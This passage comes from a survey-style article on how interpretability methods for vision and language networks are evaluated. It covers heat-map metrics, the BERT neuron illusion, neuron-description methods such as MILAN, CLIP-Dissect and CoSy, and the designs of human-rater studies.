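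But ROAR measures a new network, which may rely on different pixels from the one that produced the map. It can also miss important pixels if their neighbours carry the same information. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) altered finished maps without using the network or the data. These changes couldn't add information about the network, yet they often improved the ROAR scores. They attribute this to ROAR giving better scores to blurry maps. This could have contributed to the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which tended to remove whole objects while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Beating the random control by 50 points is still strong evidence that these maps find useful regions, though weaker evidence that they show what the original network used.

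### The value that replaces a pixel

In research on heat maps, "baseline" often means the value that stands for missing information, such as black, grey or noise, rather than a rival method or a control. "Reference value" is a clearer name. Integrated Gradients uses one for its blank starting image. If that image is black, every black pixel in the input gets an importance of exactly zero, because the method multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the reference value. A black cat could then be invisible in the heat map even if the network relied on it heavily.

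Two popular metrics that don't involve retraining, deletion and insertion, also need a reference value. Deletion replaces pixels with that value, starting with the most important, and adds up the network's score for the class after each step, so a lower total is better. Insertion starts with an image made only of the reference value and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher total is better.

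Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed Deletion scores for more than 15 heat-map methods on over 2,000 images, using 11 reference values such as zero, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' ranking changed so much with the reference value that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a suitable value.

The same thing happens in a network simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two pixels. Pixel A has value 0.2 and weight 3, and pixel B has value 0.9 and weight 1. Setting A to zero lowers the output by 0.6 and setting B to zero lowers it by 0.9, so B matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A matters more. With zero as the reference, the best ranking comes from multiplying each pixel's weight by its value,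 as Gradient × Input does. With noise, only the weights count, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient is optimal. The best ranking still depends on the reference value, but their proof seems to have a sign error. Noise of this kind raises the output wherever the weight is positive, whereas Deletion gives better scores when the output falls.

Insertion gave more stable rankings for the ResNet, but this was because it mostly measured how the network handles unusual images. About 80% of its score came from images that were far from anything in the training data, as measured by the network's activations. No existing reference value both removed information well and kept the images realistic. The network often confidently predicted a class even for an image made entirely of a reference value.

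Filling the gap with a generative model doesn't solve the problem either. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the map will mark the snow, and the generative model will replace it with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead compute an image for each network that brings the activations just before its final layer to zero. This gave a better balance between removing information and staying realistic, but it doesn't show that the resulting ranking of methods is correct.

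Different metrics can also disagree about the same maps. *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2024) compared eight methods on a ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients came first on Deletion but second to last on Insertion. Another method came first on Insertion, and a third was best at placing its highest value inside the box people drew around the object. Scoring descriptions involves a similar choice, because someone has to decide which inputs represent the absence of a concept.

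### One neuron with three meanings

Heat maps are used to explain single predictions. The most common way to describe a unit is to look at the inputs that activate it most and name what they have in common. A study of the language model BERT found a similar problem with this method.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT. For each sentence they recorded the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at a marker in front of the text, and treated each number as a neuron. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 depended on the collection:

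- In questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton.
- In a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, they began with a date and reported an event, such as plans for a football stadium.
- In novels, they described people taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Anyone who had seen only one collection could have written a confident description.

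To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether they shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a similar length. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two people judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether it contained top or random sentences.

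| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were real, since they were far more common there than in random sentences. But patterns found in one collection rarely appeared in the others, and the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

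Random directions also did as well as neurons, whereas rotating AlexNet's units had removed most of its detectors. Perhaps the neurons in BERT's last layer are not special, or perhaps reading ten top sentences is too weak a test to show that they are. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. It was also small, with five to eight neuron sets per collection, and covered only one layer in detail.

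Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ from one collection to the next. Second, BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together, so the top ten for any direction are often neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Top sentences resembled their nearest neighbours more closely in sets with a pattern than in sets without one. Third, people see patterns too readily. The most generous of the six annotators found 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest found 0.56.

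In the Quora collection, the most unusual 1% of sentences, those furthest from the rest, also filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion still remained when the researchers left these sentences out.

Some neurons did have a more stable relation to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single collection, this pattern appeared for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. The pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs.

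They advised testing descriptions on several datasets. Scoring a description on held-out sentences wouldn't be enough if those sentences also came from Quora, because they would probably still support the claim that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs. A year later, Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same dependence on the dataset in image networks. A description written from top examples is therefore partly a claim about the text those examples came from. For instance, "among Quora questions, this neuron responds most to questions about songs" may be true even if the same claim without "among Quora questions" is false.

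### Claims that could turn out false

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attributed the problems with both heat maps and single neurons to researchers relying on pictures that felt convincing and seldom saying what result would prove them wrong. They also discussed two user studies suggesting that people gain little from heat maps. In one, the maps didn't help people predict a network's answers, and in the other they helped only slightly.

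They show how to strengthen a claim about neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as curves:

1. Such neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. Nothing could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
2. If they matter, we should find some. This could be false, but finding a few reveals little, especially without knowing how many would occur by chance.
3. If the network needs them, switching them off should lower its accuracy.
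4. Switching off a curve neuron should lower accuracy on round objects, and by more for neurons that respond more selectively to curves. If the network instead stores curves across many neurons, removing that combined direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The fourth version includes a rival explanation and the result that would favour it. Leavitt and Morcos cite evidence that makes this explanation worth taking seriously. Researchers had found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative, but switching it off hardly affected the network's ability to tell the two apart. Leavitt and Morcos had also trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond to particular classes, and these networks did as well as those trained without it, or sometimes better.

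A neuron can respond to positive reviews without being necessary for recognising them, so such results don't make a description false. They weaken the inference from what activates a unit to what the network uses it for. A description of what activates a unit is falsifiable if it predicts activations on new inputs, including inputs that should leave the unit inactive. For example, the song description of neuron 221 implies that Wikipedia sentences about stadiums should activate it only weakly. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for 38% of the pairs of collections they compared across neurons, so such predictions would often fail.

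*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* is a position paper that presents its advice as good practice, not as a discovery. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research which intervenes on a network's parts comes closer to the position paper's standard than earlier work did, and that its hypotheses are weakly to moderately falsifiable. It adds that this research still lacks stable units to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

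## 2021–2024: Written descriptions of vision neurons

Network Dissection and its successors could only name concepts that someone had outlined in photographs. From 2022, researchers loosened this limit with models that connect images and text, and most of the methods in this section can describe a unit with almost any word or phrase. Free text is harder to score because no dataset outlines things like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", which is one of the new descriptions. Each group therefore needed another way to score its results, and most designed their own.

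### MILAN: predicting what a person would write

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, treated the task as captioning. Their method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that activate a unit most strongly, marks the regions where the activation is in the unit's top 1%, and describes in one phrase what those regions share.

They first paid crowd workers to do the same for about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three workers described each unit, at eight cents per description. Hernandez and colleagues used the resulting 60,000 texts, called MILANNOTATIONS, to train two models. A captioning model estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would write description *d* for the image regions *E*. A language model that sees no images estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would write *d* for any unit at all. MILAN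 then looks for the description with the highest value of

wpmi(*d*) = log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*).

The second term penalises phrases that people use for many units. Suppose workers would write "animals" with probability 0.10 and "dog faces" with probability 0.04 for one unit, but with probabilities 0.05 and 0.002 across all units. The unit's images make "animals" twice as likely and "dog faces" 20 times as likely, so "dog faces" scores higher if λ is 1.

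But a weight of 1 tended to produce clumsy text, because it also penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and chose among candidates that the captioning model already rated as likely. In the invented example, "animals" then scores −1.70 and "dog faces" −1.98, so the vaguer phrase ranks higher. This may be one reason MILAN's descriptions are often generic. On held-out units they used about 1,000 different words, compared with 4,600 in the workers' texts.

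### CLIP-Dissect: matching units to a word list

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided the cost of human descriptions by using CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, and the product of two such lists is large when the text fits the image. The method has three steps:

1. Compute this product for every probing image and every candidate word, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
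2. Run the images through the target network and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose products best match the activations.

Oikarinen and Weng tried four formulas for step 3 and settled on one they call SoftWPMI:

SoftWPMI(*t*) = Σₓ log[1 + *b*(*x*)(*p*(*t* | *x*) − 1)] − λ log *p*(*t*)

Here *t* is a word, *x* is an image, and *p*(*t* | *x*) is the probability CLIP assigns to *t*, out of all the words, for image *x*. The last term again penalises words that fit every unit in the layer, this time with λ = 1. The new part is *b*(*x*), the probability that image *x* belongs among the unit's examples. Oikarinen and Weng set it to 0.998 for the most activating image, lowered it evenly to 0.97 for the hundredth, and used 0 for all others.

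An image with *b*(*x*) = 0 adds log 1, which is zero, so it has no influence. If *b*(*x*) were 1, an image for which CLIP gave a word a probability of 0.0001 would multiply that word's overall probability by 0.0001. With *b*(*x*) at 0.97, the same image multiplies the word's probability by 0.03 instead, so one odd image is less likely to rule out a good word.

The CLIP-Dissect paper tested its method on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50, each of which is known to detect one ImageNet class. The score for each description was its cosine similarity to the class name, after a sentence-embedding model called mpnet had converted both to vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.53, Network Dissection 0.30 and MILAN 0.28. CLIP-Dissect's score depended heavily on its list of candidate words, ranging from 0.42 with Network Dissection's concepts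 to 0.97 with the class names themselves.

In the fairest comparison, Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect used the same images and concepts. CLIP-Dissect found the exact class name for 58% of 267 output units of a scene network, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, even though only Network Dissection used the human pixel labels.

The ResNet-50 result is weaker evidence, because Oikarinen and Weng had chosen SoftWPMI for its performance on the same output units. SoftWPMI named 95% of them correctly from a list of the classes, compared with 16% for plain cosine similarity. Output units are also easy for this method to name, because training makes each one respond to a single named class and CLIP is good at matching images to class names. A hidden unit may respond to something that has no short name.

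### Contrasts, rankings and generated pictures

*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) also used images that do not activate the unit. Its method, FALCON, crops the strongly activating images, uses CLIP to find captions for them in a large collection, and ranks the words that the captions share. It then contrasts these images with similar ones that have low activation to help rule out wrong words. For example, if dogs on lawns activate a unit but empty lawns don't, "grass" is probably the wrong word.

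*Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which keeps a fixed list of labels but doesn't need outlines. For each unit, INVERT picks the label, or logical combination of labels, with the highest AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random image with the label activates the unit more than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

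In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) combined three existing models in a method called Describe-and-Dissect. A captioning model describes the images that most activate a neuron, including crops of the active regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises what the captions have in common and writes five candidate descriptions. Stable Diffusion then generates ten pictures for each candidate. The method chooses a candidate based on how strongly its pictures activate the neuron and how closely they resemble the original images. In one case, this step replaced "Visual Elements" with "colorful festive settings".

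### Linear Explanations: describing the whole range

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect, FALCON and Describe-and-Dissect focus on a unit's strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this leaves out. They zeroed each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each ImageNet validation image.

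The 15 most activating images, the number MILAN uses, accounted for 0.26% of a unit's total effect. The top 100, the number CLIP-Dissect uses, accounted for 1.5%, and the top tenth of all images for 31%. Each top image mattered about eight times as much as an average one, but there were very few of them. The totals probably overstate the importance of weak activations because they add up absolute changes, so thousands of tiny changes in both directions can make up a large share even if they cancel out.

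A linear explanation predicts a unit's activation on image *x* as a weighted sum of concepts:

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁*P*(*c*₁ | *x*) + *w*₂*P*(*c*₂ | *x*) + …

*P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that concept *c* is present in the image. With the description "2 × dog + 1 × pet", the prediction is 3 for a picture of a pet dog, 1 for a pet cat and 0 for a car. Oikarinen and Weng find the concepts and weights as follows:

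1. Estimate *P*(*c* | *x*) for every concept and image, either from human labels or with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They adjust SigLIP's output so that it agrees with ImageNet's labels as well as possible.
2. On 70% of the images, find the weights that minimise the squared difference between predicted and real activations, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short description from the concepts with the largest weights. At each step, try the ten best remaining concepts and add the one that most improves the prediction. Stop at ten concepts, or earlier if the improvement is too small.

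One ResNet-50 unit activates strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dog-like animals. The linear explanation includes both, while the earlier methods describe only the snow.

To score descriptions, Oikarinen and Weng adapted simulation, a test that OpenAI had introduced for language models. A second SigLIP model, different from the one that helps write the descriptions, predicts the unit's activations on 10,000 unseen images from the description alone. The first score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. The other, the ablation score, measures what happens to the network's loss *L* when the predictions replace the real activations:

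α = 1 − Σ|*L*(predicted) − *L*(real)| / Σ|*L*(mean) − *L*(real)|

A score of 1 means that the replacement changes nothing, and 0 means that the predictions are no better than using the unit's mean activation every time. These are the averages for ResNet-50:

| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
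| Linear Explanations, human labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The rival methods were at a disadvantage in this test because each offered a single phrase, while a linear explanation could use up to ten concepts, with weights fitted to predict activations. The SigLIP version could also have benefited from the similarity between the two SigLIP models, but it kept its lead when Oikarinen and Weng used a simulator from a different model family. Every method had low ablation scores, and even the best descriptions removed only about 7% of the disturbance caused by replacing a unit with its mean.

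### Who competed with whom

The table shows the main comparisons in four of the papers.

| Method | Rivals scored | Rivals left out, and the stated reason | Score | Probing images | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Network Dissection, Compositional Explanations, plain captioning | none named | BERTScore against workers' texts | ImageNet or Places | 10,336 | 0.31–0.38, against 0.21–0.25 for Network Dissection |
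| CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection, MILAN | Compositional Explanations: at least 200 times slower, and possible to combine with CLIP-Dissect | similarity to class name | ImageNet validation set (Broden for Network Dissection) | 1,000 output units | 0.53, against 0.30 and 0.28 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | MILAN | Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect: their word lists can include the class name | similarity to class name | ImageNet validation set and Broden | 1,000 output units | 0.46, against 0.28 |
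| Describe-and-Dissect | Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect | FALCON: appears only in selected examples, no reason stated | crowd workers' choice of best description | ImageNet validation set and Broden | 1,000 hidden units | best for 51–55%, against 19–23% for CLIP-Dissect |
| Linear Explanations | Network Dissection, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection and MILAN on three of five networks: they need a grid of activations | correlation with predicted activations | validation set of the network's own data | 2,048 in ResNet-50 | 0.38, against 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect |

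Each of the four methods won every comparison that the table lists from its own paper. Three of the four papers introduced the score on which their method won: MILAN's similarity to workers' texts, CLIP-Dissect's similarity to class names, and simulation for images. Only the paper on Describe-and-Dissect reused the main test from an earlier method's paper, and it did not include that earlier method in the comparison.

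Bai and colleagues' concern about word lists was reasonable, since CLIP-Dissect scored 0.97 when its list contained the class names. But it also scored 0.53 with a list of common English words, which would have put Describe-and-Dissect second with 0.46. These scores are probably comparable, because both papers report the same MILAN score on this test, 0.2788. The crowd workers preferred Describe-and-Dissect, although those in a later comparison of five methods rated CLIP-Dissect higher.

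Speed was a weaker reason for leaving Compositional Explanations out of the comparison. CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes to label five layers of a ResNet-50, while Compositional Explanations took more than 14 hours. That is a good reason to prefer CLIP-Dissect in practice, but comparing the quality of the descriptions would have required only a sample of units.

The other two papers from 2023 only partly fit the same pattern. Bykov and colleagues also used output units with known labels, and their method, INVERT, matched or beat Network Dissection on every task. Kalibhat and colleagues ran their own crowd study, in which people saw images that produced high and low activations and chose the best description.

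### Comparing descriptions with human texts

MILAN's score, BERTScore, measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context. BERTScore then pairs each word in the new description with the most similar word in the human text, so "puppy" gets some credit if the worker wrote "dog". The average similarity is the precision *P*. Matching each word in the human text to the description in the same way gives the recall *R*, and the final score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

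Hernandez and colleagues also report how well the workers' texts matched each other.

| Network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN | Workers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

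MILAN's descriptions matched the workers' more closely than the workers' matched each other. MILAN had been trained on thousands of such descriptions, so it could produce typical wording, which is close to many of them. Its higher agreement therefore doesn't show that it described the units more accurately than people did. Wording also affects the scores of rival methods. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores of Compositional Explanations to its smaller vocabulary and complicated formulas. A formula with many ANDs and NOTs will look unlike a worker's sentence even when it fits the unit.

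The workers' disagreement suggests that many units have no single correct description. For one unit, three workers wrote "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". All three may be fair summaries of the same 15 images, but a description that matches one will score badly against the others.

Bai and colleagues showed how badly this can distort a comparison. They scored several methods against the workers' texts for 103 hidden units of a ResNet-152, choosing units for which at least two of the three texts were similar. They then gave every unit the same description, "depictions".

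| Description | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.739 | 0.197 | 0.837 |
| MILAN | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.847 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.777 | 0.109 | 0.849 |
| "depictions" for every unit | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.854 |
| Another worker's text | 0.788 | 0.122 | 0.848 |

(These BERTScores are much higher than the earlier ones, probably because Hernandez and colleagues used a rescaled version.)

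Overall, the word "depictions", which carries no information about any unit, beat all three methods on every measure, and on two measures it even beat another worker's description. The order of the methods also depended on the measure, with Describe-and-Dissect first on two and last on the third. Bai and colleagues had some reason to reject a test on which their own results were mixed, but anyone can check how a constant description scores. Their sample also left out the units on which workers disagreed most, which should have made the test more reliable. Describe-and-Dissect did narrowly beat "depictions" on two measures in the last of the four layers. Still, Bai and colleagues were right to conclude that the workers' descriptions can't serve as ground truth for comparing methods.

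Hernandez and colleagues called their comparison a sanity check and argued that descriptions should prove useful. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on pictures that often had the class name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names in that corner. They used MILAN's descriptions to find units that respond to text. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while deleting units chosen without regard to their descriptions raised it by less than one point. This result is better evidence for the descriptions than the BERTScores are, although it only covers units that respond to text.

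Other papers still used BERTScore. *DeViL* (2023), a paper on another captioning method, reports an average of 0.382 for its own method, 0.362 for MILAN and 0.381 for ClipCap, a general captioning model. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because giving every neuron the same one-word description might score higher than all three.

### FIND: functions with known answers

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of missing answers by testing describing methods on more than 2,000 functions written so that their behaviour is known in advance. A method can choose inputs and see the outputs, but cannot see the code. There are 1,000 functions on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and a smaller set that imitates parts of language models. One function in the smaller set returns a country's capital, except for countries in Asia. Others return a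 high number for words related to a topic, such as plants, and a low number for other words.

To make the topic functions, Schwettmann and colleagues asked a language model, Vicuna-13B, whether a word belongs to the topic and used the probability of "yes" as the function's output. They checked this against words chosen by people, and the average output was 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated ones.

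The scoring depends on the type of function:

- For numbers, the method writes code *g* to imitate the function *f*. It succeeds if the mean of (*f* − *g*)² divided by the mean of *f*² is below 0.1 for inputs between −128 and 128.
- For strings, the code must give the right output on ten test inputs.
- For descriptions in words, a language model reads the description and picks the matching example from three input-output pairs. Two of these come from other functions, so guessing succeeds a third of the time.

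The last test can miss important details. A description that leaves out the exception for Asia would still match "Germany → Berlin". *FIND* therefore also scores whether a method reports where a function behaves differently.

Schwettmann and colleagues compared methods that use only a prepared set of examples with an agent, a language model that runs its own experiments and revises its hypothesis. The agent did better, but the best version still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's general behaviour but miss local exceptions.

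This ranking doesn't depend on human texts, but it doesn't show which vision method is better either. The functions take words and numbers as input, so MILAN and CLIP-Dissect can't be tested on them, and real units may be messier than functions that people wrote. In 2024 some of the same researchers extended the idea to vision with MAIA, an agent that can find, generate and edit images, run them through a network and update its description of a unit based on the activations.

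### CoSy: turning the description into pictures

*CoSy* proposes a shared test for descriptions of real vision units. An image generator, usually Stable Diffusion XL, makes a set of pictures from a unit's description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and two formulas compare the unit's activations on the two sets.

AUC is the fraction of all pairs in which the generated picture has a higher activation than the control photograph. The mean activation difference (MAD) is

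MAD = (mean of generated − mean of control) / standard deviation of control.

Suppose two generated pictures have activations of 5 and 3, and three control photographs have activations of 4, 1 and 0. The generated picture has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so AUC is 0.83. The mean activation is 4 for the generated pictures and 1.67 for the controls, and the controls' standard deviation is 2.08, so MAD is (4 − 1.67) / 2.08 = 1.12.

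The test works well on output units, where the right answer is known. Across four networks, the true class names had average AUCs of 0.98–0.99, while randomly chosen class names had 0.44–0.49. *CoSy* then compares three methods on 50 units from a late layer of each of six networks. Each table cell gives the AUC, then the MAD.

| Network and training data | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
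| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.93 / 3.85 | 0.93 / 3.23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.44 / −0.08 | 0.95 / 4.98 | 0.96 / 4.62 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.78 / 1.29 | 0.89 / 1.67 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 / 0.37 | 0.95 / 4.59 | 0.73 / 2.70 |
| DenseNet-161, Places365 | 0.56 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 2.52 | 0.85 / 2.21 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.65 / 1.11 | 0.92 / 3.73 | 0.94 / 3.54 |

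INVERT scores best or ties for best on AUC in five of the six networks, and CLIP-Dissect scores best on MAD in five. Most of the gaps between the two methods are small compared with the variation between units. Bykov, Kopf and Höhne worked on both INVERT and CoSy, and CoSy acknowledges that INVERT may benefit because it selects its labels by AUC.

MILAN's scores are close to chance, although it had scored higher than competing methods on BERTScore. FALCON also did poorly in a separate test on ResNet-18. MILAN's low scores may be partly due to the image generator, because MILAN often produces descriptions that are hard to draw, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns". A correct description of a unit that responds to white areas could therefore score poorly. *CoSy* argues in response that a description should be understandable, but people easily understand "white areas".

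A more general objection is that generated pictures favour descriptions that are too narrow. CoSy tests precision but not recall, so "dog" would score as well as "pet" for the hypothetical pets neuron from the first section. If dogs activated the neuron slightly more than cats did, "dog" would score higher than "pet", and the breed that activated it most might score higher still.

INVERT provides some evidence of this tendency, since it uses AUC on real photographs and has a setting that makes its labels broader. For one unit in a ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues found that broader labels had lower AUCs. A broader label can be wrong, but the additional activations it explains do not raise its AUC. The last step of Describe-and-Dissect may have the same bias, because it also chooses descriptions by how strongly generated pictures activate the unit. CoSy is therefore better at detecting wrong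 descriptions than at choosing between two plausible ones.

Some later work adopted these shared measures. *LINE* (2026), which presents a new description method, uses CoSy's public code and the simulation test from Linear Explanations, with the same SigLIP simulator. On the simulation test, it compares LINE with INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect, but not with Linear Explanations, which scored best when Oikarinen and Weng introduced the test.

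## 2015–2026: What human raters were asked to do

Many papers on describing vision units also include a study with human raters, whose judgement researchers often treat as the gold standard. How much such a study can show depends on which images the raters saw and what they had to decide.

### Judging a unit's top images

The oldest design shows raters the images that activate a unit most strongly. In the 2015 study of scene networks, Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers name the common theme of such images. Once software wrote the descriptions, raters only had to judge them. Oikarinen and colleagues note that *Network Dissection*, *CLIP-Dissect* and the Describe-and-Dissect paper all showed raters a neuron's top images with one or more descriptions and asked how well the descriptions matched the images.

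This design costs only about six cents per page of 15 images on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. But, as the pets example showed, it measures only recall, so it can miss very large errors in precision. Suppose a collection of 50,000 photographs includes 20,000 of animals, and a neuron is active only on 50 photographs of beagles. Raters who see 15 of those 50 can reasonably approve the description "animals", although its precision is only 50 in 20,000, or 0.25%. The design also leaves out images that activate the neuron weakly.

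Asking raters to choose between several descriptions helps a little, because they would probably prefer "beagles" to "animals". But this preference for specific descriptions can also lead them to choose details that fit only the images they see. If all 15 beagles were on grass, raters might choose "beagles on grass" over "beagles", even if the neuron responds just as much to beagles on sofas.

### Predicting which image activates the unit

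In another design, people predict how a unit will respond to new images. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this design to test feature visualisations, which are synthetic images made by adjusting pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation, with extra rules that make the result look less noisy. Researchers had relied on these images for years to work out what units detect.

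The units were channels of GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014. In the main version of the task, each trial had three parts:

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate the channel strongly and nine that activate it least. They are either all photographs or all synthetic.
2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the channel's range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that they think activates the channel strongly, and says how confident they are.

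Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the accuracy in two laboratory experiments, the first with ten people and the second with 23.

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, second experiment | 73% | 65% |

Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that participants did better with them. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In the first experiment, a third condition showed no reference images, as a control. Accuracy was close to chance, so participants could not work out the answer from the pairs of photographs alone.

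Participants who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Channels that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones, which goes against the suspicion that published examples are unusually good. But the experiments had so few participants that they could have missed small differences.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the participants also had to choose between photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is a good reason to prefer photographs as explanations, but it doesn't show what the participants had understood. Someone could match two images by their general look without being able to say what the channel detects. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right image, and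 could not explain how the participants had done it.

They also designed the task to be as easy as possible, so 92% is an upper limit. Because the two photographs come from opposite ends of the channel's range, a rough idea of what it detects is often enough. A person who believed that the beagle neuron detects animals, for example, would choose correctly whenever the other photograph showed a car. Unlike the top-image design, the task includes inactive images, but it exposes an overly broad idea only if those images are close to the concept.

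### Newer networks were no easier to predict

Researchers can also use the same task to compare networks. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) moved it from the laboratory to Mechanical Turk and tested 767 units from nine networks. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. After passing practice trials, each participant completed 40 real trials, mixed with five obvious ones that checked their attention. Thirty people judged each unit.

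Larger networks could be expected to do better for two reasons. Networks trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's, which suggests that they rely on features similar to the ones people use. Larger networks also have more units, so they have less need to store several features in one unit. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images.

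With photographs as references, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored below GoogLeNet. Accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but neither the more accurate networks nor those that behaved more like people were easier to predict.

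Photographs helped raters more than synthetic images did for every network on which Zimmermann and colleagues tested both, as they had in the laboratory. Synthetic images worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that fool a network) than for the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped far more. A 2021 follow-up by some of the same researchers had found synthetic images helpful, but no more helpful than photographs.

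The finding that scale did not help is fairly secure, because it holds across several networks and doesn't depend on the synthetic images. The claim that newer networks are worse than GoogLeNet is less secure. Zimmermann and colleagues took GoogLeNet's units only from the ends of its main blocks, as earlier studies had, but took units for most other networks from many more kinds of layer. This difference could explain some of GoogLeNet's advantage.

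A score of 80% also overstates how well people understood the features. Performance fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by choosing photographs with less extreme activations. People who had studied 18 reference images therefore knew what distinguished the extremes but much less about the range between them. Methods that write descriptions from only the most strongly activating images use even less information.

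Both studies measured how predictable the units were, without using any descriptions. This matters for comparing methods because a poor score can be due to the unit. If no short phrase predicts a unit's activations, every description method will score poorly on it.

### Labelling images from the whole range

Oikarinen and colleagues wanted raters to judge descriptions on the whole range of activations. Their raters see a description and 15 images, and select the images that contain the described concept. They don't need to know anything about the neuron. The researchers then compute the correlation between these labels and the neuron's activations, which one can write as an average over all *N* images:

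*r* = (1/*N*) Σ *āᵢ* *c̄ᵢ*

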